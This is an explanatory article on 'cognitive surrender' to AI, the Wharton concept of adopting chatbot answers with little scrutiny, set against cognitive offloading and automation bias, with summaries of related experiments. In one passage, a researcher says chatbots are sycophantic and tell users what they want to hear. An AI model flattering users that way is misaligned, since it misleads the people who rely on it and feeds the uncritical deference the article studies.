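# Cognitive surrender to AI, compared with cognitive offloading and automation bias

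## Background: the Wharton preprint and the ideas it builds on

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, instead of reasoning for oneself. The term in this sense comes from Steven Shaw, a postdoctoral researcher, and Gideon Nave, an associate professor of marketing, both at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Their 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describes three experiments in which people solved short reasoning problems and could ask a chatbot that the experimenters had set to give some wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who asked the chatbot followed its wrong answers about four times in five.

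Psychologists already had two terms for related behaviour. Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work a task demands. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and checking information oneself, along with the errors that result. For example, a pilot might miss a failing engine because no warning light came on. A student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot and hands in the reply without ever having considered the question has surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense.

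Real cases are less tidy than these. One could also describe the student as offloading the essay or as relying too much on an automated aid, and much of the argument over the new term is about whether it describes anything the older two don't. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection questionnaire for people who use AI, distinguishes offloading from surrender by whether the person's own reasoning stays engaged. By that definition, the difference depends on the user's thinking and not on the tool or the task, which makes it hard to observe. The vocabulary isn't settled either. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a perspective article about doctors, uses the term "cognitive delegation" for a similar slide, in which offloading becomes delegation once the software takes over weighing the evidence and forming the diagnosis.

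### How the term spread

Shaw and Nave's preprint went largely unnoticed outside the university for its first few months. They explained it in *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, an interview for the school's outlet, Knowledge at Wharton, where Nave called their proposal "provocative to some degree." The general press began covering it in April. Kyle Orland of the technology site Ars Technica published *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* on 3 April, and Gizmodo published *‘Cognitive Surrender’ Is a New and Useful Term* within days. By the end of the month, Dolan (2026) had covered it for the psychology news site PsyPost in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*.

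A second wave of media coverage came in June, when Business Insider ran a piece on people who let chatbots make their decisions and The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* relayed the story. Many readers first met the term then, but Shaw and Nave had defined it in their January preprint, which remains the source for the definition. No revised or journal version appears to have replaced it.

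The Next Web used "cognitive surrender" more loosely than Shaw and Nave, who had studied logic puzzles with a single right answer. It applied the term to Carolyn Yoo, a former software engineer who asked the chatbot Claude for help in deciding whether to leave a job, and to Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate a user's personal dilemma and then vote on it. Neither case has a correct answer to measure surrender against. The article also credits Shaw and Nave with arguing that relying on AI gradually weakens a person's own thinking through disuse. Nave did express that fear to Knowledge at Wharton, comparing critical thinking to a muscle, but the experiments provide no evidence for or against it because none of them followed people over time. Shaw and Nave describe their results as a snapshot and list the effects of repeated use among the open questions.

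The phrase also appeared earlier in the sociology of religion. Berger (1977), in *Secular Theology and the Rejection of the Supernatural*, applied it to theologians who, in Berger's view, recast their faith in terms that a secular intellectual elite would accept. (Gizmodo wrongly dates Berger's use to the 1990s.) Langdon Gilkey, one of the theologians Berger criticized, dismissed the phrase as "more emotive and polemical than precise" in *Responses to Peter Berger* (Gilkey, Ogden and Tracy, 1978).

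### Fast and slow thinking

The title of the Wharton preprint plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 bestseller by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The book popularized dual-process theory, the view that human thinking comes in two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive. People use it to read the mood on a friend's face or finish the phrase "bread and ...". System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful, and people use it for tasks such as multiplying 17 by 23 without paper.

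Others proposed dual-process theories before Kahneman. Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, described two parallel modes of processing, a rational one and an emotionally driven "experiential" one. Jonathan Evans, who also helped develop the theory, started even earlier. In an interview with Social Science Space, *Paper to advance debate on dual process theories genuinely advanced debate* (2024), he recalled having worked on dual-process theories of reasoning for twenty years before reading a book published in 1996. Keith Stanovich and Richard West later introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" when they combined several such theories into one framework, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

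Stanovich and West gave two reasons why some people reason better than others. People differ in how much deliberate thinking they can manage, which depends on things like working memory. They also differ in how inclined they are to start deliberating when an answer has already come to mind. Psychologists measure something close to this inclination with a questionnaire on "need for cognition," which is how much a person tends to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. For cognitive surrender, the inclination matters at least as much as the capacity, because someone who is able to solve a problem may still not try, and a chatbot that offers a finished answer gives them another reason not to.

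In the version of the theory that Evans set out in 2006, people answer from intuition by default and turn to slower, analytic thinking only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure, for example because two considerations support different answers or because the first answer came suspiciously easily. The analysis may then confirm the first answer or replace it.

Deliberation does not guarantee correction, though. *Thinking Twice* (2026), a paper on decisions made with AI assistance, draws on work by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues to distinguish two responses to noticing a conflict. A person may rationalize, working to justify the first answer without considering another, or may engage in cognitive decoupling, holding the first answer back and looking at alternatives. Both use System 2, but only decoupling gives the person much chance of catching a wrong first answer. So someone who reads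 a chatbot's explanation carefully and thinks of more reasons to agree with it has deliberated, but may be no more likely to catch an error.

Shaw and Nave extend this account by adding AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They suggest that AI's fluent, confident answers can weaken the signal that would otherwise prompt a person to deliberate.

### Disputes over the two systems

Psychologists disagree about whether there are two systems. Shaw and Nave concede that the distinction is "simplistic and not immune to criticism," and they cite three critiques. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul questioned in 2009 whether the evidence supports a division into two systems. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments rest on common principles, so a person can apply the same rule of thumb quickly or carefully. David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in 2018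 that the theory groups together features that often don't occur together. System 1 is supposed to be fast, unconscious, effortless and unintended, but a practised driver, for example, brakes quickly and effortlessly while fully intending to.

A milder complaint is about the lesson people draw from the theory, that intuition makes mistakes and reason corrects them. *The System 3 Method*, an education paper that uses "System 3" in an unrelated sense, warns against ranking reason above intuition in this way. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* gives the counterexample of experienced doctors, whose fast judgment is largely accurate pattern recognition built up through years of practice.

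This criticism does less damage to the basic idea of cognitive surrender than one might expect. To say that somebody accepted a chatbot's answer without working on the problem, one needs only the everyday observation that people sometimes think a question through and sometimes don't. The criticism is more serious for the claim that AI forms a third system alongside the other two. If the first two are loose labels for a spread of mental habits, it is unclear what adding a third would mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* takes a middle position that seems about right, which is that the two systems remain useful as an organizing metaphor but should not be treated as sharply bounded parts of the mind.

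### The Cognitive Reflection Test

To find out whether people are thinking, Shaw and Nave needed problems on which thinking makes a visible difference, so they used the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the decision researcher Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

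Most people's first thought is 10 cents. It is wrong, and a quick check shows why: if the ball cost $0.10, the bat would cost $1.10, and the pair would come to $1.20. To get the right answer, call the price of the ball *x*. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*x* = 0.10

*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answer comes from splitting $1.10 into a dollar and ten cents and overlooking that the dollar is the difference between the prices, not the price of the bat.

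Gizmodo explained the test with another problem of the same type. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes and all 100 work at the same time, but the pattern of the numbers suggests 100 minutes.

A wrong answer on a CRT problem reveals more about how the person reached it than a wrong answer on most tests, which might reflect ignorance, a slip or a guess. Each CRT problem has one particular wrong answer that comes from intuition, and someone who writes "10 cents" has very probably stopped at the first thing that came to mind. The mathematics is light, so lack of schooling explains fewer of the failures than it would on a harder test. Several earlier studies that Shaw and Nave cite also found that people do worse on the test when they have to hurry,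 which supports reading the scores as a sign of deliberation.

The problems also suit a study of chatbots because people can check the answers themselves. Someone who accepted a chatbot's wrong figure for the safe dose of an unfamiliar drug might be acting sensibly, since they would have no way to check it and some reason to think the chatbot was better informed. That excuse mostly doesn't apply to the bat-and-ball problem, because anyone who can add $0.10 and $1.10 can catch the mistake. Experimenters can also have the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a short, plausible explanation, so that it looks like a mistake a reasonable adviser might make.

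Shaw and Nave used seven problems of this kind, adapted from earlier work by Nave and a colleague, and had people type their answers instead of choosing from a list, which makes it harder to guess the right number. But the bat-and-ball problem is famous, and someone who has seen it before can answer "5 cents" from memory without reflection. Trick puzzles are also a narrow sample of what people ask chatbots about. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the CRT captures one specific form of thinking, and they call for studies with other material, such as judgments of probability, everyday decisions and moral questions.

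## How the Wharton researchers define cognitive surrender and why they wanted a new term

Before they ran any experiments, Shaw and Nave suspected that AI was changing how people think. On a 7 April call with the policy news service The Capitol Forum, published as *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw said that students' emails had been losing their quirks and mistakes. A simple request would arrive with a long chain of reasoning attached, and answering it could feel like writing to a chatbot. Nave pointed out that an email shows only the finished product, so they needed a theory and then laboratory studies to learn what had gone on in the student's mind.

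### A third system outside the brain

Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory starts from a criticism of dual-process theories, which place all thinking, fast or slow, inside a person's head. They call this the "brain-bound cognition assumption" and argue that it fits badly with how people now let ChatGPT plan a trip, follow Google Maps and accept a dating app's choice of partner. Dual-process theories can treat software as a tool or as a prompt for thought. In their view, however, these theories don't account for how people decide from moment to moment whether to trust the software, overrule it or let it take over. Shaw and Nave call this ongoing decision "dynamic delegation."

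To make room for it they add System 3, or artificial cognition, which they define by four properties:

- **External.** The reasoning runs on computers outside the nervous system, so people cannot find out by introspection how it reached an answer.
- **Automated.** Algorithms do the work, including recognizing patterns, predicting, summarizing and combining information, at a speed and scale that no person could match.
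- **Data-driven.** The quality of the output depends on the data behind it, and gaps and biases in the data carry over.
- **Dynamic.** The system responds in real time to its user and its surroundings.

A printed encyclopedia is external but has none of the other properties, except perhaps a loose dependence on data. A pocket calculator is external and automated, but it was not trained on data. System 3 includes recommendation systems and route-finding apps as well as chatbots. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that the term does not refer to any particular product, and that the technology would outlast the companies now selling it.

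The preprint describes System 3, "when well-trained," as capable of neutral, nonpartisan and emotion-free output. Teddy Downey, who hosted the call, asked how anyone could know that a system was well trained. Nave conceded that they couldn't, and added that human minds are biased too. Shaw said the description was about what the technology could become, and that today's chatbots have their own biases.

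Shaw and Nave insist that System 3 is more than a metaphor, and call it a "functional cognitive agent." On the call, Nave said it belongs beside the other two because System 1 is easy to use and System 2 is analytical but takes work, while AI is analytical, or at least seems so, and takes almost no effort. Someone with a chatbot therefore no longer has to choose between a quick guess and hard thought, and Nave told Knowledge at Wharton that just having this option changes how people use both intuition and deliberation.

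AI can reduce a person's own thinking or prompt more of it. A ready-made answer may arrive before the person has formed a hunch, or remove the reason to think any further. But an answer that contradicts what the person expected may prompt them to think, and a chatbot can suggest options to weigh or point out a flaw in a first guess. Tri-System Theory covers all of these cases, and cognitive surrender is only one of them.

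### The definition and its variants

Shaw and Nave formally define cognitive surrender as a "behavioral and motivational tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to an AI system. They add that this is especially likely when the system's output is fluent, confident, or delivered with little friction.

People can hand over effort without handing over judgment or responsibility. Someone who uses a spreadsheet to add up expenses still judges which ones to claim. A manager who asks a chatbot to choose between two job candidates, and hires the one it names, has handed over judgment as well. The manager has also handed over responsibility if they would answer a complaint by blaming the chatbot. The words "behavioral and motivational" refer to people's adoption of the answer and their lack of inclination to work on the question themselves.

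The definition applies whether the AI is right or wrong. A person who accepts the correct answer of "5 cents" from a chatbot without thinking has surrendered just as much as one who accepts the incorrect answer of "10 cents."

The definition doesn't mention awareness either, and the two researchers' statements about it vary. In the preprint they write that people may not know when or why they have deferred, and may even come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own, which makes unawareness a possible result of surrender. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave made unawareness part of the meaning, describing the person as adopting the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred." Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who knowingly lets a chatbot decide. Yet on the April call Nave said that policymakers should leave alone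 people who want to surrender and will take responsibility for it.

Shaw and Nave also describe surrender as three different kinds of thing. In their paper's abstract, it is an act, "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny." A person may surrender on one question and reason carefully through the next, so researchers can count each instance. The Wharton experiments rely on this meaning because they score people's answers to individual problems.

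The introduction describes surrender as a state in which AI output has entirely replaced judgment. Because a state lasts for a while, it makes sense to ask what puts people into it and what brings them out. Shaw often talks this way, telling Dolan that users "slip into" or "fall into" surrender.

When the preprint compares surrender with automation bias, it describes surrender as "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence," or a standing readiness to rely on AI for one's beliefs. The word "tendency" in the formal definition also suggests a disposition. A disposition belongs to a person, as need for cognition does, and persists when the person isn't using AI. Accepting a single AI answer is weak evidence of it, since someone who is usually careful may be tired or in a hurry. To measure it, a researcher would have to observe the same people over many tasks and occasions.

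Whether "cognitive surrender" means an act or a disposition affects how it compares with the older terms. Surrender differs from offloading as an act, in how a person handles a particular question. The claim that surrender is broader than automation bias depends much more on treating it as a disposition.

### Six routes from a question to an answer

The preprint describes six routes a person can take from a question to an answer when AI is available. The table applies them to the bat-and-ball problem, which asks for the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, and the correct answer is 5 cents.

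| Route | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Question → System 1 → answer | "10 cents" comes to mind and the person writes it down. |
| Deliberation | Question → System 1 → conflict or uncertainty → System 2 → answer | The person thinks of 10 cents, notices that the total would be $1.20, and works out 5 cents. |
| Cognitive offloading | Question → System 1 or 2 → System 3 as an assistant → System 1 or 2 → answer | The person sees that the prices must differ by a dollar, has a chatbot do the algebra, and tests the result against the question. |
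| Cognitive surrender | Question → System 1, briefly → System 3 → System 1, optionally → answer | The person reads the problem, asks the chatbot, and writes down whatever price it gives. |
| Hybrid routes | Various loops between the systems | The chatbot gives 10 cents, and the person adds up the prices and rejects it. |
| Autopilot | Question → System 3 → answer | The person copies the problem into the chatbot unread and pastes back the reply. |

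Cognitive surrender differs from offloading in how the person treats the chatbot's reply. Someone who is offloading reasons about the reply and can adapt it to the problem or reject it. Someone who has surrendered applies System 1 at most, which may register that the answer sounds right. If the chatbot answers the bat-and-ball problem with 10 cents, the person who is offloading still remembers that the bat must cost a dollar more than the ball, so they can catch the mistake. The person who has surrendered writes down 10 cents. If the chatbot gives 5 cents instead, both write the same correct answer, although they reached it differently.

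Offloading and surrender may also differ before the person consults the AI. In the notes to their diagram of the theory, Shaw and Nave describe offloading as delegation from System 2, whereas surrender follows only minimal involvement of System 1. On that description, someone who offloads has already begun to think. But Shaw and Nave's list of routes also allows offloading to start from System 1, so what the person does with the AI's reply distinguishes the two more reliably.

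In surrender, the question reaches the person's mind, if only briefly, while on autopilot it "never enters the brain side of the brain boundary." A student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot and hands in the reply has surrendered if they took in the question, and is on autopilot if they didn't read it. The formal definition by itself would cover both cases, since the student defers judgment, effort and responsibility in each, so only the list of routes separates them.

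In one hybrid route, a person gets 5 cents from the chatbot, adds $0.05 to $1.05, and adopts the answer because the sum is $1.10. In another, a person accepts 10 cents and then finds a reason for it, perhaps that taking a dollar from $1.10 leaves 10 cents. Shaw and Nave also include slow changes in intuition. Someone who has worked through many such puzzles with AI might begin to think of a different answer first.

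Shaw and Nave don't draw a consistent line between hybrid routes and offloading. Their list classes overriding the AI as a hybrid route, but in scoring their experiments they counted it as offloading when people rejected a wrong answer and then solved the problem.

### Why they thought the older terms fell short

Shaw and Nave argue that neither cognitive offloading nor automation bias can explain surrender on its own. They describe offloading as strategic and limited to a task, with the person still doing the reasoning, and surrender as an "uncritical abdication of reasoning itself." They also distinguish surrender from the tendency to save mental effort, for which psychologists call people "cognitive misers," because in surrender the person also gives up control over the answer. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education that the "locus of control" shifts from the person to System 3 and that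 this distinction "didn't have a name before this paper."

Under this definition, people can use the same tool for offloading or surrender. Satellite navigation is one of the preprint's standard examples of offloading, but on the April call Nave compared surrender to following GPS directions into a lake. A driver who follows the suggested route while watching the road has handed over the navigation, while the driver in the lake has also stopped judging whether the directions make sense. Nave said that smaller failures of the same kind already happen, such as academic papers and policy reports citing works that don't exist.

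Shaw and Nave consider automation bias too narrow a concept because they understand it as specific errors with automated tools. These are errors of commission, in which a person follows the tool's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. They present surrender as a wider dependence, in which people do more than follow the system and "stop deliberative thinking altogether." This can happen even when the AI is right and the person makes neither kind of error.

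Shaw and Nave say that Tri-System Theory builds on earlier work about thinking with outside help. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner described how members of a group divide up the work of remembering. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that objects such as notebooks can form part of a person's mind, and in 2016 the philosopher Michael Lynch wrote about people relying on digital sources for knowledge. According to Shaw and Nave, their theory adds the choice, made in real time, between offloading to an AI, trusting it and overriding it.

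People have always deferred to doctors and lawyers, and Downey asked whether consulting another person might have the same effect. Nave answered that dual-process theory is about effort, and that AI is unusual because it is easy to use, always available and never tired. Shaw added that a doctor or lawyer is an expert in one area, while a phone gives access to fairly accurate answers in almost any. Shaw expects AI to become even easier to use as people move from phones and laptops to devices such as AI glasses. According to the Wharton Executive Education article, human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to weigh what they say. AI, in Shaw's description, sounds confident and seldom indicates that a subject is outside its area.

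### What surrender should look like, and when to expect it

Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will accept the AI's advice without analysing it, rarely override it, give shorter justifications for their answers, and feel more confident even when they are wrong. They also expect these people's accuracy to rise when the AI is right and fall when it is wrong. The prediction about justifications seems plausible, because somebody who hasn't worked through a problem has little to say about why the answer is right. The Wharton experiments tracked overrides and confidence, but justifications were not among their main measures.

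The preprint lists five conditions that should make surrender more likely:

- time pressure
- a complex task
- little knowledge of the subject
- high trust in AI
- a wish for mental ease

Shaw and Nave think the AI's apparent authority, the way it presents an answer, and people's beliefs about their own reasoning ability probably matter too.

Shaw and Nave argue that people treat a fluent, confident answer as authoritative and so feel less of the doubt that normally prompts deliberation. They add that time pressure makes this doubt less likely to arise and makes asking the chatbot the easiest option. They expected people to deliberate more if they were paid for correct answers and told immediately whether each answer was right, because they would have a reason to check and a signal that checking was worthwhile.

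Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational." Where a decision depends on probabilities, risk assessment or large amounts of data, a statistical system may do better than a person, and deferring to it may be the best choice. Nave said on the call that if the AI is right, as it often is, it makes sense to surrender and get more done.

They still think something important has changed, because the quality of the decision now depends on the AI and the person may not know that they have deferred to it. Shaw told Dolan that surrender can improve speed and accuracy but moves agency to the AI, and that people should consider where in their lives they accept this. Shaw considers calibration the most important skill, which here means telling when AI is helping a person think and when it is doing the thinking for them.

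### How they explained it in April 2026

On the April call, Nave singled out two findings as the signs of surrender and called the combination a "power couple." When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it did worse than people without one. They were also more confident.

The preprint describes the signature a little differently, as accuracy rising when the AI is right and falling when it is wrong. Nave explained on the call that the fall is more informative. Good advice will improve people's scores "no matter what people do" with it, so a rise reveals little about how they were thinking. If scores fall below the level people reach alone, the chatbot has led some of them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. In the bat-and-ball problem, these people would have worked out 5 cents by themselves but wrote 10 cents after asking the chatbot. The rise in confidence makes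 matters worse because it gives them less reason to check their answers.

On the call, Shaw described how a person might move from offloading to surrender. Someone begins by giving AI a structured task that it does well, such as writing the code for a website. The website works, so they trust the AI more and start using it for other subjects, such as their mental health or a book they are writing, where it may be much less reliable or where the value lies in having ideas of one's own. They follow its answers there as readily as they did with the code, without knowing that the error rate has changed. No single step need feel like giving anything up, and Shaw said that people may not realize it is happening. Shaw also told Dolan that chatbots are partly to blame because they are engaging and sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell users what they want to hear.

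Neither researcher concluded that people should avoid AI. Nave, who teaches a class on creativity, compared good use of it to prescription swimming goggles, which help a swimmer see better without swimming for them, and recommended treating AI as a partner while keeping control. Shaw advised thinking first and prompting afterwards. For the bat-and-ball problem, that would mean working out a price before opening the chat window, then comparing it with the chatbot's.

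## Cognitive offloading: how it works and whether surrender is different

Much of Shaw and Nave's case for a new term depends on calling offloading strategic, but the standard definition doesn't use that word. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define offloading as physical action that changes "the information processing requirements of a task" to reduce mental effort. They give two everyday examples: programming a phone to remind you of an appointment, which people usually decide to do, and tilting your head to look at a rotated picture, which people rarely do deliberately.

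The definition covers an action and its effect on the amount of mental work. It leaves open whether the person chose well, whether they kept thinking about the problem, and whether they checked what the aid gave them.

### How people decide to offload

Risko and Gilbert's explanation of why people offload centres on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging how likely one is to forget a name. People offload more when a task is more demanding and when they expect to do badly without help. A shopper will probably trust their memory for two items but write a list for twelve. In effect, people weigh the effort an aid would save and the mistakes it would prevent against the trouble of using it.

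In key points reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, Risko and Gilbert say that this weighing depends on self-assessment, which can be wrong, and that such errors may lead people to offload when they shouldn't or fail to when they should. In *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, Boldt and Gilbert found direct evidence that people's beliefs about their memory affect offloading. People who felt less sure of their memory set more reminders, however well they actually remembered, whether they had learned the reminder strategy from the experimenters or thought of it themselves.

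### People set more reminders than pay off

To tell sensible reliance from excessive reliance, a researcher needs to know what the best choice would have been. *Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) used a task that lets researchers calculate this. Participants drag numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of an on-screen box. Occasionally a new circle appears in blue, orange or pink for two seconds before fading to yellow. When its number comes up, the participant has to drag it to the side of the box that matches its original colour.

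Participants can hold these instructions in their heads, or they can move each coloured circle next to the correct side straight away, so that its position reminds them later. A correct circle earns 10 points from memory but only 1 to 9 points with reminders, and the smaller amount changes from trial to trial. The break-even value for reminders is

10 × (accuracy from memory) ÷ (accuracy with reminders)

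Suppose a correct circle is worth 10 points from memory, and someone gets 60% right from memory and 100% right with reminders. Memory earns that person 6 points per circle on average, so reminders break even when they are worth 6 points per circle. If they are worth only 5, the person should use memory. The researchers find the value at which the person actually switches to reminders. Someone who switches below the break-even value is using too many reminders.

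People in all the experiments set too many reminders, partly because they underrated their own memories. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, report that the excess disappeared when the experimenters advised participants which strategy was likely to score more. But in another of the experiments, easy practice and positive feedback made one group overconfident about their memories, and they still set too many reminders. If misjudging their memories were the only cause, they should have set too few. Gilbert and others think people also use reminders to avoid mental effort, and in later work, paying people for good choices reduced the excess.

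Correcting people's self-assessments has had less consistent effects than giving them advice. Engeler and Gilbert had half of their 116 participants predict their score before each practice trial, then told them how far off they were. The training removed their underconfidence, but they still used too many reminders. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tried a shorter version with a small cash bonus for the top half of scorers. In their first experiment, with 164 people, the untrained group switched to reminders at about 5.1 points on average, against a break-even value of 6.7, while the trained group switched at 6.3, against 7.1.

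Their second experiment, with 416 people, did not reproduce this drop in average overuse, the preregistered outcome. The typical distance between people's choices and their own best strategy, in either direction, did shrink, from 2.4 points to 2.0. This measure makes sense because some people set too few reminders, and training should lead them to set more. But Ngai and Gilbert had not preregistered it, so the evidence is weaker than their first experiment suggested.

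### Better performance now, weaker memory later

Offloading can be a good choice for the task at hand and still have a downside later. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 everyday objects on a tablet. The original and the copy were never visible together, so students could either memorize several objects at a time or keep going back to look. Going back more often counted as more offloading. Half the students had to wait two seconds for the original to appear, which made looking less convenient.

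Students who had no wait looked an average of 3.6 times per arrangement, compared with 2.3 times for those who had to wait. Excluding waiting time, they also finished sooner, in 49 seconds rather than 55, and made no more errors. But in a surprise memory test afterwards, they put only 5.9 of the 12 objects back in the right places, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

Further analysis suggested that the second group remembered more mainly because they looked less often, rather than because they used the two seconds to rehearse. Within each group, the students who looked more often remembered less.

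The students' goals also mattered. In a second experiment with 172 new students, those who knew about the test looked less often and remembered more, although heavier offloaders still did worse. In a third, students who had to offload as much as possible but knew that a test was coming almost completely avoided the loss. People can therefore still learn while using an aid if they are trying to.

The original arrangement in these experiments was always correct, so offloading reduced what students remembered but did not lead them to accept wrong answers. The experiments lasted only about an hour, so they don't show the effects of long-term reliance. PsyPost's *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* notes that a newer study of reminders by Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm also leaves those effects open.

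### Offloading to language models

People using a chatbot have to predict both how an unfamiliar system will perform and how they would do alone. Yu, Cheng and colleagues tested predictions about time in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026). They studied 1,237 American adults, using short tasks such as naming Olympic medalists, summarizing an article or explaining how to boil an egg. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take with and without help. The other did them, either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026.

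Tasks took about as long with AI as without it, but people had expected AI to save them 68 seconds per task. Yu and colleagues call this the speedup illusion. People expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only 17 seconds. Tasks with AI took 58 seconds longer than people had predicted, while predictions about working alone were off by less than three seconds on average.

AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, but on a logic puzzle it added nearly two minutes, partly because GPT-4o gave long and confusing explanations. People spent most of the time writing prompts and reading and using the replies. The model took only about three seconds to reply, so a faster one would have made little difference.

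People did find the work easier with AI, by 0.6 points on a seven-point effort scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake ease for speed, although they didn't test this directly. If so, turning to a chatbot to save time is a mistake, though it works for people who want to think less. People who said they disliked thinking also expected AI to save more time.

These results are group averages, since mostly different people made the predictions and did the tasks. Every task was meant to take under five minutes. Yu and colleagues excluded incorrect and careless answers before comparing times, so the study can't show how often people accepted the model's mistakes.

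Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, looked at how much of a problem people hand over. In August 2026 they had 704 adults in Britain practise fraction sums and then take a test without AI. Most participants had an assistant during practice that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only if they asked for it. Maier and colleagues call such a request "answer offloading," and they tried two ways of discouraging it:

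- **Feedback.** After each sum, a short message described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding.
- **Reward.** A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points were worth no money.

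People with only the assistant asked for the full answer on 18% of the sums that counted, compared with 13% for people who also got feedback. Across all the groups with an assistant, feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Both results are borderline. They pass the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had registered in advance, but the usual 95% intervals are 0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The reward made people use the assistant less overall, but it did not clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores.

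The feedback is called metacognitive, but people who received it were no better at predicting their test scores or telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They may have asked for fewer answers just because the messages made them notice each request.

Simply having access to the assistant made little difference to test scores. People who practised without AI scored 65% and people with the assistant alone scored 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who asked for full answers more often did worse, but they may have been weaker at fractions to begin with. As with reminders, people who were less confident in their ability offloaded more. So did people low in need for cognition.

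### How strategic is ordinary offloading?

In the reminder experiments, people chose help they would have done better without. In the speedup illusion, they expect to save time, but most of that saving doesn't occur. Neither finding proves that offloading is thoughtless, because people can weigh up a choice and still get it wrong. For example, someone who underrates their memory may deliberately set too many reminders.

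Some offloading seems to be habitual rather than deliberate. When Maier and colleagues gave participants no feedback, those who requested a full answer to one sum did so again on the next 70% of the time. The rate fell to 56% with feedback, which suggests that some of the repetition was avoidable, though some may have occurred because both sums were hard. Many everyday cases involve even less deliberation. Few people weigh the pros and cons before tapping a contact's name instead of recalling the phone number.

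Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender can also be strategic when they say it need not be irrational. Calling offloading "strategic" therefore describes it at its best but doesn't distinguish it from surrender.

Their other test, whether the person's own reasoning stays engaged, is more useful but needs a qualification. Offloading always stops some mental work, since that is its purpose. A shopper with a list no longer tries to remember the milk, but still makes the judgments around that task, such as whether to buy milk at all and what to do if the shop has run out.

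### A calculator, a satnav and a chatbot

The table compares three aids by how much of this judgment a person keeps. A chatbot appears twice because people can use it in very different ways.

| Aid | What the person delegates | Who frames the problem | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | One operation, such as a sum | The person, who chooses the numbers and what to do with them | The person, with a rough estimate |
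| Satellite navigation | The choice of route | The person sets the destination and the device compares routes | The driver, by watching the road and the signs |
| Chatbot asked for one step | A defined piece of work, such as some algebra | The person | The person, by testing the result against the original question |
| Chatbot given the whole question | The framing, the working and the conclusion | Mostly the chatbot | The person, but only by taking up part of the problem again |

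Failing to check a result isn't enough to turn offloading into surrender. Gizmodo, explaining Risko and Gilbert's idea of offloading, gives the example of an accountant who uses a calculator instead of working out a client's figures mentally. People rarely check a calculator, but an accountant who trusts its total hasn't surrendered, because the accountant decided which figures to include.

The bat-and-ball problem shows why it matters who chooses the method. A person who types 1.10 − 1.00 into a calculator gets 0.10, the tempting wrong answer. The calculator subtracted correctly, but the person made a mistake by choosing to subtract. A chatbot given the whole problem chooses the method too, and if it chooses badly, the person may never have thought about the problem enough to notice.

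Satellite navigation falls between the two. The device chooses the route for the driver, but the driver keeps seeing evidence on the road of whether the choice was a good one. Chatbot answers often come with no such evidence. A wrong summary of a report can look just like a right one to someone who hasn't read the report.

Yu and colleagues saw people use a chatbot in both of the ways in the table. Nearly a fifth of the prompts were copies of the task instructions, so those participants didn't even word the question themselves. Copying lowered reported effort slightly but saved no significant time. Others had done much of the thinking before they typed anything. One person, given a dilemma about whom to save from a runaway trolley, asked the chatbot for three reasons on each side but made the decision themselves.

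### A separate kind, or the far end of offloading?

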